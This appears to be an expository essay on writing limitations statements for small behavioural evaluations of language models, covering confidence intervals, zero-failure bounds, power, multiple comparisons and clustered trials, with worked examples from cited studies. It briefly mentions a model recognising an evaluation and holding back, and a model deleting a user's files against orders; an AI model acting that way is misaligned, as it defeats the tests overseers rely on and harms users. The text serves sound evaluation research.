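# Limitations statements in reports of small AI evaluations

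## What a limitations statement in a small evaluation has to do

A behavioural evaluation counts how often a language model shows a defined behaviour, such as deceiving a user, complying with a harmful request or resisting an instruction, whereas a capability benchmark counts how many questions a model answers correctly. Many behavioural evaluations are small, with a handful of test situations, a few dozen outputs and one percentage per model. The limitations statement is the part of the report where the authors explain which features of the study limit the conclusions its results can support. It matters a good deal in a small evaluation because a single test situation can change the headline figure by tens of percentage points.

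### From scenario to reported rate

Small evaluations all follow much the same procedure. Researchers define a behaviour, write situations that might bring it out, send them to the model, decide whether each output shows the behaviour, and divide the number that do by the number of cases. A scenario is one distinct test situation or prompt. A response is one model output for one scenario. Models usually generate their output partly at random, so researchers tend to collect several responses per scenario. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response shows the behaviour.

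Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, used this procedure to test whether models avoid causal claims when the evidence is too weak. Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that adopt generative AI, each containing a correlation that does not establish a cause. In one, report-writing time fell by 40% after adoption, but the workflow had improved over the same period. Four models answered each scenario ten times under an academic framing and ten times under a request for management advice, which makes 60 responses per model and framing and 480 in all. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scored each response 0, 1, 2 or 3, and Okumura counted a 2 or a 3 as cautious. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 60 management responses, 10 counted as cautious, the reported rate of 16.7%.

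Several choices in the evaluation procedure can change the reported rate even if the model stays the same. One is the judge's cut-off. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates most of the procedure. Its judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the reported rate is the share that scores 7 or more. A lower cut-off could raise that rate but not lower it. Another choice is what counts as the behaviour. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether 60 models give up a position when a user pushes over four turns, and counted a conversation as "folded" if the model gave way in any turn. This rule includes cases where the model warns a user against a bad plan and later withdraws the warning. In the scenario about a user who wants to quit work and day-trade, 86% of the folds were of this milder kind, and in the rest the model endorsed the plan.

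A limitations statement also has to define a trial, the unit that the denominator counts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word only for one attempt at one task, but the unit can also be a scenario or a whole attack campaign. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, insists that authors state the unit, and gives a published example of why it matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output in 4 cases out of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But the developers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the judge had scored 1,640 responses. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from about 0.24% (4 in 1,640) to 1.2% (20 in 1,640). The rate per response is the relevant one for deployment, because users receive responses, but nobody can calculate it from the card.

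### Why the counts stay small

Good evaluations of behaviour take a lot of researcher time, as Gupta and colleagues note, so few exist. Scenarios are one bottleneck. Parikh wrote nine, and picked the last six from eight candidates after a screening run on eleven models. Parikh tested 60 models but ran each scenario only twice per model, so each model's rate is based on six conversations in the first set of scenarios and twelve in the second.

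Reading the responses is the other bottleneck. Okumura considered it too expensive and slow to have people score all 480 responses, and checked 50 by hand, all from one model under one framing. Automation increases the number of responses much faster than the number of verdicts that a person has checked. Gupta and colleagues could generate 100 conversations per test suite, and three suites for every pairing of model and behaviour, but they validated their judge against only 40 hand-labelled transcripts across 12 behaviours, a little more than three per behaviour.

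A small evaluation can still be a sound choice. Anthropic advises teams that build AI agents to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks, because early changes to a product tend to have large effects, which a small sample can detect. That reasoning holds for early product development, but it doesn't support using so few tasks to compare two finished models that may differ only slightly.

### Observation, inference and safety

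Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish three kinds of claim that authors can base on a rate. They give the example of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. The claim that patients in the trial survived at a higher rate on the new treatment is descriptive, and nobody can dispute it. The claim that the treatment would raise survival among patients in general is an inference, which needs statistics and a view of how the trial's patients relate to the rest. The claim that the treatment is superior is an evaluation, which depends on the inference and on whether three-year survival is the right measure once side effects and cost are considered.

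Claims about behaviour follow the same steps, from observation to inference to recommendation. Okumura observed that the judge marked 10 of Sonnet 4.6's 60 management responses as cautious. One might infer that Sonnet 4.6 usually drops its caution when managers ask for advice, and conclude that companies should not let such a model inform decisions without a separate causal check. Okumura makes all three kinds of claim, and acknowledges that one of the third kind, an account of how organisations might lose the capacity to correct their own errors, is theory that goes beyond the data.

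An observed rate can be a poor basis for inference when it depends on which scenarios a study includes. Under the management framing, the four models together gave 35 cautious responses, and 34 of them came from one scenario. That scenario's prompt was a question about how the company should judge the matter, while the other five were requests for help with a recommendation or a justification. Sonnet 4.6 was cautious in all ten of its responses to that scenario and in none of its other fifty, so its 16.7% rate reflects one scenario in six. If the study had contained three scenarios of each sort, as Okumura recommends for future work, and the added ones had produced the same results as the originals, the same model would have scored 50%.

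A conclusion about safety also needs a premise that links the test prompts to the prompts that users send. Kaur shows that without such a link, even a test with no harmful outputs sets no upper limit on harm in deployment. The extreme case is a model that misbehaves only on a type of request that the test almost never contains but users make all the time.

### The target quantity

No one can say whether 16.7% is too low or 50% is too high until the authors specify what the observed rate should estimate. This target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is the rate in a stated population of scenarios and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to define it before they collect data, and to name the population, the comparator and the outcome. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measurement with sets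 of prompts, includes the unit and the denominator in the definition.

Let p(s) be the chance that the model shows the behaviour in one response to scenario s under the stated settings. The target quantity is the average of p(s) over the population of scenarios, weighted by how common each scenario is. The observed rate is k/n, where n is the number of trials and k is the number in which the judge found the behaviour. The two can differ because the tested scenarios are unlike the population, or because the rate in a small number of trials came out high or low by chance.

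Reported rates can also differ because the judge makes mistakes, and more trials don't fix that. Let α be the true rate, TPR the share of real cases that the judge catches, and FPR the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is, on average, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 90% of real cases from one system and wrongly flags 30% of its other responses, that system's reported rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second system, the reported rate is 46%, which is 14 points lower even though the two systems behave badly equally often.

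In Kaur's account, a rate depends on the model and also on the procedure for drawing out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is supposed to be attacking, and how) and the sampling protocol. To be usable, a statement of the target quantity has to specify all of these.

Authors may choose a narrow target. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for evaluating enterprise AI systems, measures only how one fully specified system performs on one fixed bank of tasks, and makes no claim about enterprise tasks in general. Unrepresentative tasks are not a defect when the target is this narrow, but a buyer with other tasks can learn little from a good score.

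### What counts as a limitation

A limitation is a fact about the study that restricts what its authors can infer about the wider population or conclude about safety. If a sentence states a limitation, at least one of the study's claims has to be weaker because of it. Published limitations sections contain plenty of sentences that fail this test.

Parikh's limitations statement is a good example because it mixes several kinds of statement in one long paragraph. In one sentence, Parikh discloses that the difference in fold rates between vendors in the second set of scenarios comes mostly from a single scenario, about a student who wants to leave nursing school to run an online shop. This is a limitation in the full sense. Removing that scenario lowers the share of variation in fold rates between models that the vendor accounts for from 44% to 30% and makes the statistical evidence much weaker,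 so Parikh demotes the finding to a secondary result.

Other sentences in the paragraph serve different purposes. The fact that the coders labelled whole transcripts rather than single turns is a method detail. It would become a limitation if Parikh claimed to know how often a behaviour occurs per turn. None of the coders was a domain expert, and Parikh treats this as a statement of scope. Lay coders suit conduct that a lay reader can judge, but the method would need experts for clinical, legal or financial material. The reminder that reliability is not validity is a general hedge. It applies equally to every study that relies on coders, and a reader cannot use it to adjust any particular number.

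The same fact can be a matter of scope or a limitation, depending on what a paper claims. Okumura wrote every prompt in Japanese. That would be scope in a paper about advice to Japanese managers, but Okumura's title refers to LLMs in general, so it is a limitation. Okumura ties it to a specific result. When asked in a follow-up message to reconsider, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered its caution in 71.4% of cases, while each of the other models did so in more than 90%. Okumura acknowledges that the way Gemini handles Japanese may explain part of the gap.

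### An invented evaluation

Suppose researchers compare two models, A and B. They write five scenarios and collect four responses per scenario from each model. They access A through its maker's interface. They access B through a reseller, a company that serves other firms' models, and set B's temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0. Some of A's responses are refusals, in which the model itself declines the request, but none of B's are.

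| Scenario | A: behaviour | A: no behaviour | A: refusal | B: behaviour | B: no behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The researchers' draft report contains the sentence "B misbehaves more than A (40% against 30%)". The figures correctly describe the results, since the judge found the behaviour in 8 of B's 20 responses and 6 of A's 20. But "B misbehaves more than A" is in the present tense and doesn't mention the scenarios or settings, so it is an inference about the two models in general. A reader choosing between them will probably conclude that A is safer.

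Before anyone can rely on the sentence in that way, the researchers have to settle four things. They need to say how many trials each percentage is based on, since each model gave twenty responses but faced only five scenarios. They also need to say which settings each model ran under, how they counted A's eight refusals, and who served each model.

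## How much a small number of trials can show

In the invented evaluation, the judge found the behaviour in 6 of A's 20 responses and 8 of B's. If the researchers repeated the evaluation with the same models, scenarios and settings, they would probably get different counts. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result by giving a range of possible true rates. A sound method produces a range that includes the true rate in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%.

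*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

The calculations below treat every response as an independent trial. Responses to the same scenario usually aren't independent, and in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that accounted for this dependence were a median of 4.1 times as wide as those that didn't. The intervals in this section are therefore a best case for generalising to other scenarios.

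### From a count to an interval

The error bar in most textbooks relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent trials follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. Write p̂ for the observed rate, k/n. The 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For A's 6 out of 20, this gives 30% plus or minus 20 points, or about 10% to 50%. Statisticians call this the Wald interval, and it works well with plenty of data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of 300 cases in 2,000 texts, where the Wald interval runs from 13.4% to 16.6%. More careful methods give almost the same interval for counts that large.

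With few trials, the formula works worst for the low rates that safety researchers hope to find. If A had misbehaved in none of its 20 responses, p̂ would be 0 and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, which would wrongly imply that the behaviour never happens. One case in 20 gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a rate cannot be negative. The formula estimates the spread of possible results from the observed rate, so a count that is very low by luck also produces an error bar that is too short.

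The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation. The binomial distribution gives the probability of every possible count for any true rate. For 6 out of 20, the lower limit is 11.9%, the true rate at which a count of 6 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 54.3%, the rate at which a count of 6 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. This method includes the true rate in at least 95% of repeated studies, and often in more, so its intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

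The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the spread from the candidate true rate p instead of from p̂. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p whose two solutions are the limits of the interval. The centre of the interval moves from p̂ towards 50%, roughly as if the researchers had run four extra trials and seen the behaviour in two of them. Because of this shift, the interval keeps a sensible width even when the count is zero.

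A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before the study. The usual choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k cases in n trials, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, so the model is called Beta-Binomial. For A it is Beta(7, 15), and its middle 95% runs from 14.6% to 52.2%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't have this meaning, though many readers assume it does.

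| 95% interval | 0 of 20 | A: 6 of 20 | B: 8 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald (normal approximation) | 0% to 0% | 9.9% to 50.1% | 18.5% to 61.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 0% to 16.8% | 11.9% to 54.3% | 19.1% to 63.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 14.5% to 51.9% | 21.9% to 61.3% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 14.6% to 52.2% | 21.8% to 61.6% |

For counts in the middle of the range, the choice of method moves each limit by a few percentage points, while every interval is at least 37 points wide. The researchers' report would be much better with any of these intervals than with none. The choice matters more when the count is zero, because the Wald interval then has zero width and shows no uncertainty.

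All four methods assume the judge's verdicts are correct. When the judge is a language model, its errors add uncertainty that none of these intervals includes. Arawjo warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on such a judge's raw scores, and demonstrates a case in which a judge with "substantial agreement" with human raters produced a false finding that looked highly significant. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a sample labelled by people and corrects the result for it. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels for this.

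### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), tested how these methods perform on small evaluations. They used simulated data so that they would know the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials. That made 80,000 simulated evaluations, and they repeated the whole process five times. For each dataset they calculated intervals by several methods, then measured each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contained the true rate. Coverage should be 95% for a 95% interval.

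Normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate too rarely at every sample size. Even with 100 trials, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had about the right coverage even in very small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend them over Clopper-Pearson intervals because the latter had more coverage than needed.

The bootstrap, a popular method, did badly too. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from the observed results and measures how much the average varies between them. If there were no failures in twenty trials, every new sample is also twenty zeros, so the bootstrap measures no variation and can't show how uncertain the result is. Arawjo's simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 trials led to the same warning against using it.

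The main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from a uniform distribution, which is also the prior that the Bayesian intervals assumed. A Bayesian interval has correct average coverage by construction when its prior is correct. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true rates clustered around a half, or towards either end, while still assuming a uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in the smallest samples, which is a safer error here than being too narrow, and the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of trials increased. None of these tests concentrated on rates of one in a thousand or less, where the most serious behaviours may lie.

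Bowyer and colleagues put "a few hundred datapoints" in their paper's title, but they deny that the normal approximation becomes safe above any fixed number. They argue for dropping it because the alternatives are as easy to calculate and do no worse on large samples. That seems right for a single rate, where one line of code gives a Wilson interval.

### Comparing two models

The intervals for A and B overlap heavily, but two intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test takes as given that 14 of the 40 responses showed the behaviour, and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 6 and 8 if both models had the same true rate. Only a 7–7 split is more even, and it would occur 26% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.74. If A had stayed at 6, B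 would have needed 14 out of 20 for the p-value to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

A large p-value doesn't show that the models are equal. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives an interval for the difference that runs from B's true rate being 18 points below A's to it being 36 points above. The data are compatible with B being much worse or with A being a good deal worse, so they give very little support to the draft sentence "B misbehaves more than A".

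Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison for small samples, partly because Fisher's test tends to be too cautious and partly because the Bayesian answer is easier to use. With uniform priors, the probability that B's true rate is higher than A's is 74%. (The match with the p-value, which measures something else, is a coincidence.) A probability of 50% would mean that the data favoured neither model, so 74% is a weak lean towards B. A buyer could reasonably give it a little weight if nothing else separated the two.

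How many trials would settle the matter? Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size when that difference is real. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of trials per model is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB))]² / (pB − pA)²

where pA and pB are the two true rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 30% and 40%, this comes to about 356 trials per model, or 712 responses in all. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the requirement. The researchers' 20 trials per model would detect a true gap of 30% against 40% only about one time in ten. For 80% power with 20 trials each, B's true rate would have to be about 73%.

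Low rates make comparisons harder still. Kaur calculates that it takes about 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall in harmful output from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power in a two-sided test. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, the power to detect the same fall is 22.6%, even in the more lenient one-sided test. Kaur also wants researchers to decide, before they run the study, the smallest difference they intend to detect. Once they have the results, they can too easily settle on a difference that the study happened to be large enough to find.

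### What zero out of twenty means

Safety evaluations often end with a count of zero, and authors are tempted to write that the model "did not" show the behaviour. A zero count still leaves room for a positive rate, and the upper limit on that rate is easy to derive. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

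(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 0 out of 20 it gives an upper bound of 15%, and the exact calculation gives 13.9%. A model that misbehaves in one response out of eight could fairly easily pass such a test. The approximation gets worse as n shrinks, so for very small n it is better to solve the equation exactly. For instance, B never showed the behaviour in its four responses to scenario 5, and the exact upper bound on its rate there is 53%.

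The 13.9% is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval in the table above puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is 16.8%. Either is acceptable, but authors should say which they used.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a system for detecting faults in a simulated policy made of separate components. The system wrongly flagged none of 20 fault-free components. They report this as an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate and compare it with a tolerance of 20% that they had fixed beforehand. The comparison is convincing because they set the tolerance first. The same result would have failed a tolerance of 10%, and they would have needed 29 fault-free components with none flagged to pass. They also decline to extend the bound to kinds of component they hadn't tested.

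A test with no failures is less reassuring when a model has many users. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. A product that handles 10,000 relevant requests a day could produce 1,390 daily failures and still be within the upper bound on the failure rate given by 0 failures in 20 trials. This assumes that users' requests resemble the test prompts, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

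### When a clean result is strong evidence

More trials lower the upper bound. According to Kaur, 0 harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. That result is useful for a behaviour that would matter only if it were common, but much less useful for rarer behaviours, since a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses to 520 prompts. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take almost 3,000 prompts.

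Kaur turns this into a general account of how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose there are two possibilities: the model has an elevated rate pᵤ, or it has an acceptable rate pₛ, which Kaur usually sets at half of pᵤ. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the rate is elevated, divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable. For a clean result it is

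Λ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds that the rate is elevated equal the prior odds multiplied by Λ. A Λ near 1 barely changes the odds, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. The table applies this to a clean run of 520 prompts, starting from even odds.

| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of elevated rate afterwards |
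|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

So the same clean result is good evidence that a model's rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, but next to no evidence that it is 0.005% rather than 0.01%. The same pattern holds in very small studies. A clean run of 20 trials favours a rate of 20% over 40% by a factor of more than 300, but favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of only about 1.1.

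In Kaur's analysis, how small the ratio must be depends on how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay deployment unnecessarily. If a regulator considers unsafe deployment a hundred times worse and starts from even odds, a clean result must cut the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Kaur argues that beyond a certain point, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging the test.

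The argument assumes that the trials are roughly independent, that the scoring rule stays fixed, and that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. If the model can recognise an evaluation and hold back, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The argument also compares just two rates, but the choice of a 50% reduction matters little for rare behaviours. Even if the alternative is a perfect model that never misbehaves, a clean run of 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.59 against a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is still weak evidence.

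Kaur also claims that a clean result can outweigh an observed failure. With 520 prompts, and again assuming a 50% reduction, the clean result is the stronger evidence when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%, and a single harmful response is the stronger evidence below that. The claim is correct but easy to misread, because above about 0.27%, as Kaur notes, a single harmful response also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than none would. At an elevated rate of 1%, for example, one would expect about five harmful responses in 520. The two results therefore favour different rates, with the clean result stronger, only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

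A clean result also becomes more informative when the test better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. The formula works for any procedure if pᵤ and pₛ are replaced by the chances that the procedure draws out harm from an unsafe and from an acceptable model. Kaur gives the example of an expert's attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails, one trial cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Matching that would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The figures are invented, and a laboratory would have to measure its own campaign's success rate on a model known to be unsafe before relying on such a calculation.

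### Many comparisons and moving totals

When there is no real difference, up to one test in twenty gives a p-value below 0.05, so an evaluation that runs many tests will produce some false findings. If A and B were identical and the researchers compared them on each of 20 independent behaviours, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 64%. Parikh's study of how models respond to pressure from users includes 60 models, which make 1,770 possible pairs. Testing every pair could produce nearly 90 false differences.

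Rankings have the same problem even when nobody calculates a p-value. Suppose ten models all have a true rate of 30% and each gets 20 trials. The lowest count will typically be about 3 and the highest about 9, so a chart would show rates from 15% to 45% for models with the same true rate.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which is less severe, multiplies the smallest p-value by the full number, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state, responses failed a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases with an added orchestration policy and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +15.7. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.116, which rose to 0.579 after Holm's correction across the family of safety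 comparisons. *PresenceBench* presents the difference as "hypothesis-generating" and does not claim that the policy makes responses less safe. If it had given only the failure rates, 8.3% and 1.4%, it would have appeared to show a sixfold increase in risk.

Changing the number of trials after seeing the results causes a similar problem. If researchers test for a difference after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Reported rates can also be biased. If a team runs trials until the model first misbehaves, then reports one case out of the total, a true rate of 10% will be reported as 26% on average, because short runs give very high rates.

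Repeating an evaluation can also produce a clean result by chance. A model with a true incident rate of 5% has a 36% chance of having no incidents in 20 trials. A team that runs five such batches, perhaps adjusting something minor each time, has an 89% chance of seeing at least one clean batch. If the team reports only that batch, the rule of three no longer applies to it. Adding trials is often sensible, but readers need to know that trials were added, and every trial has to stay in the denominator.

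### Should anyone publish twenty trials?

Given intervals this wide, the best argument against publishing small evaluations at all is that the literature fills up with exaggerated differences when researchers publish only their significant results. With 20 trials per model, Fisher's test can't give a p-value below 0.05 unless the two observed rates differ by at least 25 points. If the true gap is 10 points, any study of this size that finds a significant gap overstates the true gap by a factor of at least 2.5.

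That is a good reason to publish small studies with their intervals, whatever they find. Some questions need only one case. If a model produces instructions for a weapon, or deletes a user's files against orders, and other people can reproduce the result, then the model is capable of that behaviour, however many clean trials there are elsewhere. Kaur expresses this as another likelihood ratio. A reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports a false positive. If ε is 5%, the odds rise by a factor of 20. A clean result is only weak evidence that the model can't produce the output, because a model capable of a rare behaviour will usually pass the test too.

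A single flagged response could be the judge's mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses will, on average, flag one in 20 responses from a harmless model. Someone should read the flagged response and run the scenario again to check whether the result can be reproduced.

However, an existence proof doesn't give a useful estimate of the rate. Zhu and Chang report 1 out of 20 for a different measure in their simulation, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. A behaviour at the bottom of that range might never cause problems in a small deployment, while one at the top would make most products unusable. Authors who find one case in 20 can report that the model does this under the conditions they describe, but they can't expect readers to plan around a rate of 5%.

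Small studies can also reveal large effects. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) counted how often models showed several protective behaviours towards a user under different deployment conditions, with 30 trials in each. For one behaviour, Claude's Wilson interval ran from 70% to 95% in one condition and from 7% to 34% in another. Thirty trials were enough to show a difference of that size, at least for the one scenario the study used. The paper states that its intervals do not support conclusions about other scenarios.

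### What to disclose about the count

Reports should give the numerator and denominator for every rate. "30%" could mean 3 out of 10, with an exact interval from 7% to 65%, or 30 out of 100, with an interval from 21% to 40%. With both numbers, readers can calculate any interval they like, which they can't do from a percentage alone.

Authors should give an interval for each rate and name the method used to compute it. For a zero count, they should also state whether the bound is one-sided. Wilson is a reasonable default for a single rate, and Clopper-Pearson suits authors who want guaranteed coverage and can accept a somewhat wider interval. If the claim is about a difference between models, the interval should be for the difference.

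Authors should also state how many trials they planned, how they chose that number, and whether they stopped early or added more. If they had no plan, they can say so briefly. In the invented evaluation, the researchers could honestly write that they chose 20 responses per model to keep the cost down, and that this was enough to reliably detect only very large differences.

Finally, the report should give the number of comparisons the team made, including those that found nothing notable, and any correction it applied for multiple comparisons. The count should cover every model, behaviour, scenario and prompt variant tested. Without it, readers can't tell whether a striking result came from the only test or was the best of forty.

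## When repeated trials are not independent

The confidence intervals for A and B treat each model's 20 responses as independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict another. The scenario counts suggest that this is wrong for A, which misbehaved in all four responses to scenario 1, two of the four to scenario 2, and none of the other twelve. Seeing A misbehave once in scenario 1 would have helped predict that it would do so again, so the later responses to that scenario added less information than the first.

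How much evidence repeated trials provide depends on what the researchers want to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test. The same distinction applies to misbehaviour rates. "A misbehaves in 30% of responses to these five scenarios" and "A misbehaves in 30% of responses to scenarios like these" are different claims that need different error bars.

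### What more responses can tell

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in a test are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The variance of the observed rate then has two parts:

variance = [Var(p(s)) + E[p(s)(1 − p(s))]/m] / J

Here J is the number of scenarios, m is the number of responses per scenario, p(s) is the chance of the behaviour in one response to scenario s, and E is the average over scenarios. The first term measures how much p(s) varies between scenarios, and the second measures how much responses to the same scenario vary. Adding scenarios shrinks both terms, but collecting more responses per scenario shrinks only the second.

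In Miller's example, p(s) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two responses per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

In the invented evaluation, the two claims about A have very different standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors in each direction. For A's rate on these five scenarios, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, since only scenario 2 gave mixed results. This is probably too low, because a scenario with four matching responses may still have a rate other than 0% or 100%. For A's rate on scenarios of this kind, the standard error is about 18 points. The formula for independent trials gives 10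 points, which is too large for the first claim and too small for the second.

NIST, the US standards agency, published Keller and colleagues' work and summarized it in *New Report*, which notes that some pairs of models differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of questions the benchmark represents. A report that doesn't specify whether its estimates are for the benchmark or the wider population can therefore present a real difference on one set of questions as a general difference between models.

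### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for trials that come in groups, which Kaur applies to safety tests. The design effect is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of responses per scenario, or the average number if it varies. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two responses to the same scenario. It is 0 if the choice of scenario makes no difference to the outcome, and 1 if all responses to the same scenario have the same outcome.

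The formula follows from adding up variances. Suppose each response has variance v. If all n responses were independent, their total would have variance nv. But each response also shares a covariance of ρv with each of the m − 1 other responses to its scenario, which adds n(m − 1)ρv. The total's variance is therefore nv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where the factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information.

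With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Each model's 20 responses then contain as much information as 20/2.5 = 8 independent ones, and the interval should be √2.5 ≈ 1.6 times as wide. The table shows what the researchers could have gained by using their effort differently.

| Scenarios | Responses per scenario | Total responses | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
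| 5 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 40 |

With five scenarios, the effective sample size cannot exceed 5/ρ, or 10 here, however many responses the researchers collect. Spreading the same 20 responses over 20 scenarios would have given two and a half times as much information about the general rate. However, it would have required writing 15 more scenarios, and one response to each could not have shown how consistently the models behave within a scenario. Two responses per scenario are often a reasonable compromise.

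Two tests with the same average score can have quite different values of ρ. NIST gives the example of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on each of which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, and their results varied more from one table question to another. Repeating a table question would therefore add less information than repeating a logic question.

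A small ρ can still matter when each group has many responses. Kaur calculates that with ρ at 0.1 and 25 responses per group, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. The usual estimate from the scenario counts puts ρ at about 0.73 for A and slightly below zero for B. Five scenarios are too few to estimate ρ well, so the true values may be much closer together. Kaur would let researchers report an upper bound on ρ instead. The most cautious choice is ρ = 1, which makes the effective sample size equal to the number of scenarios.

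### A rate that rests on two scenarios

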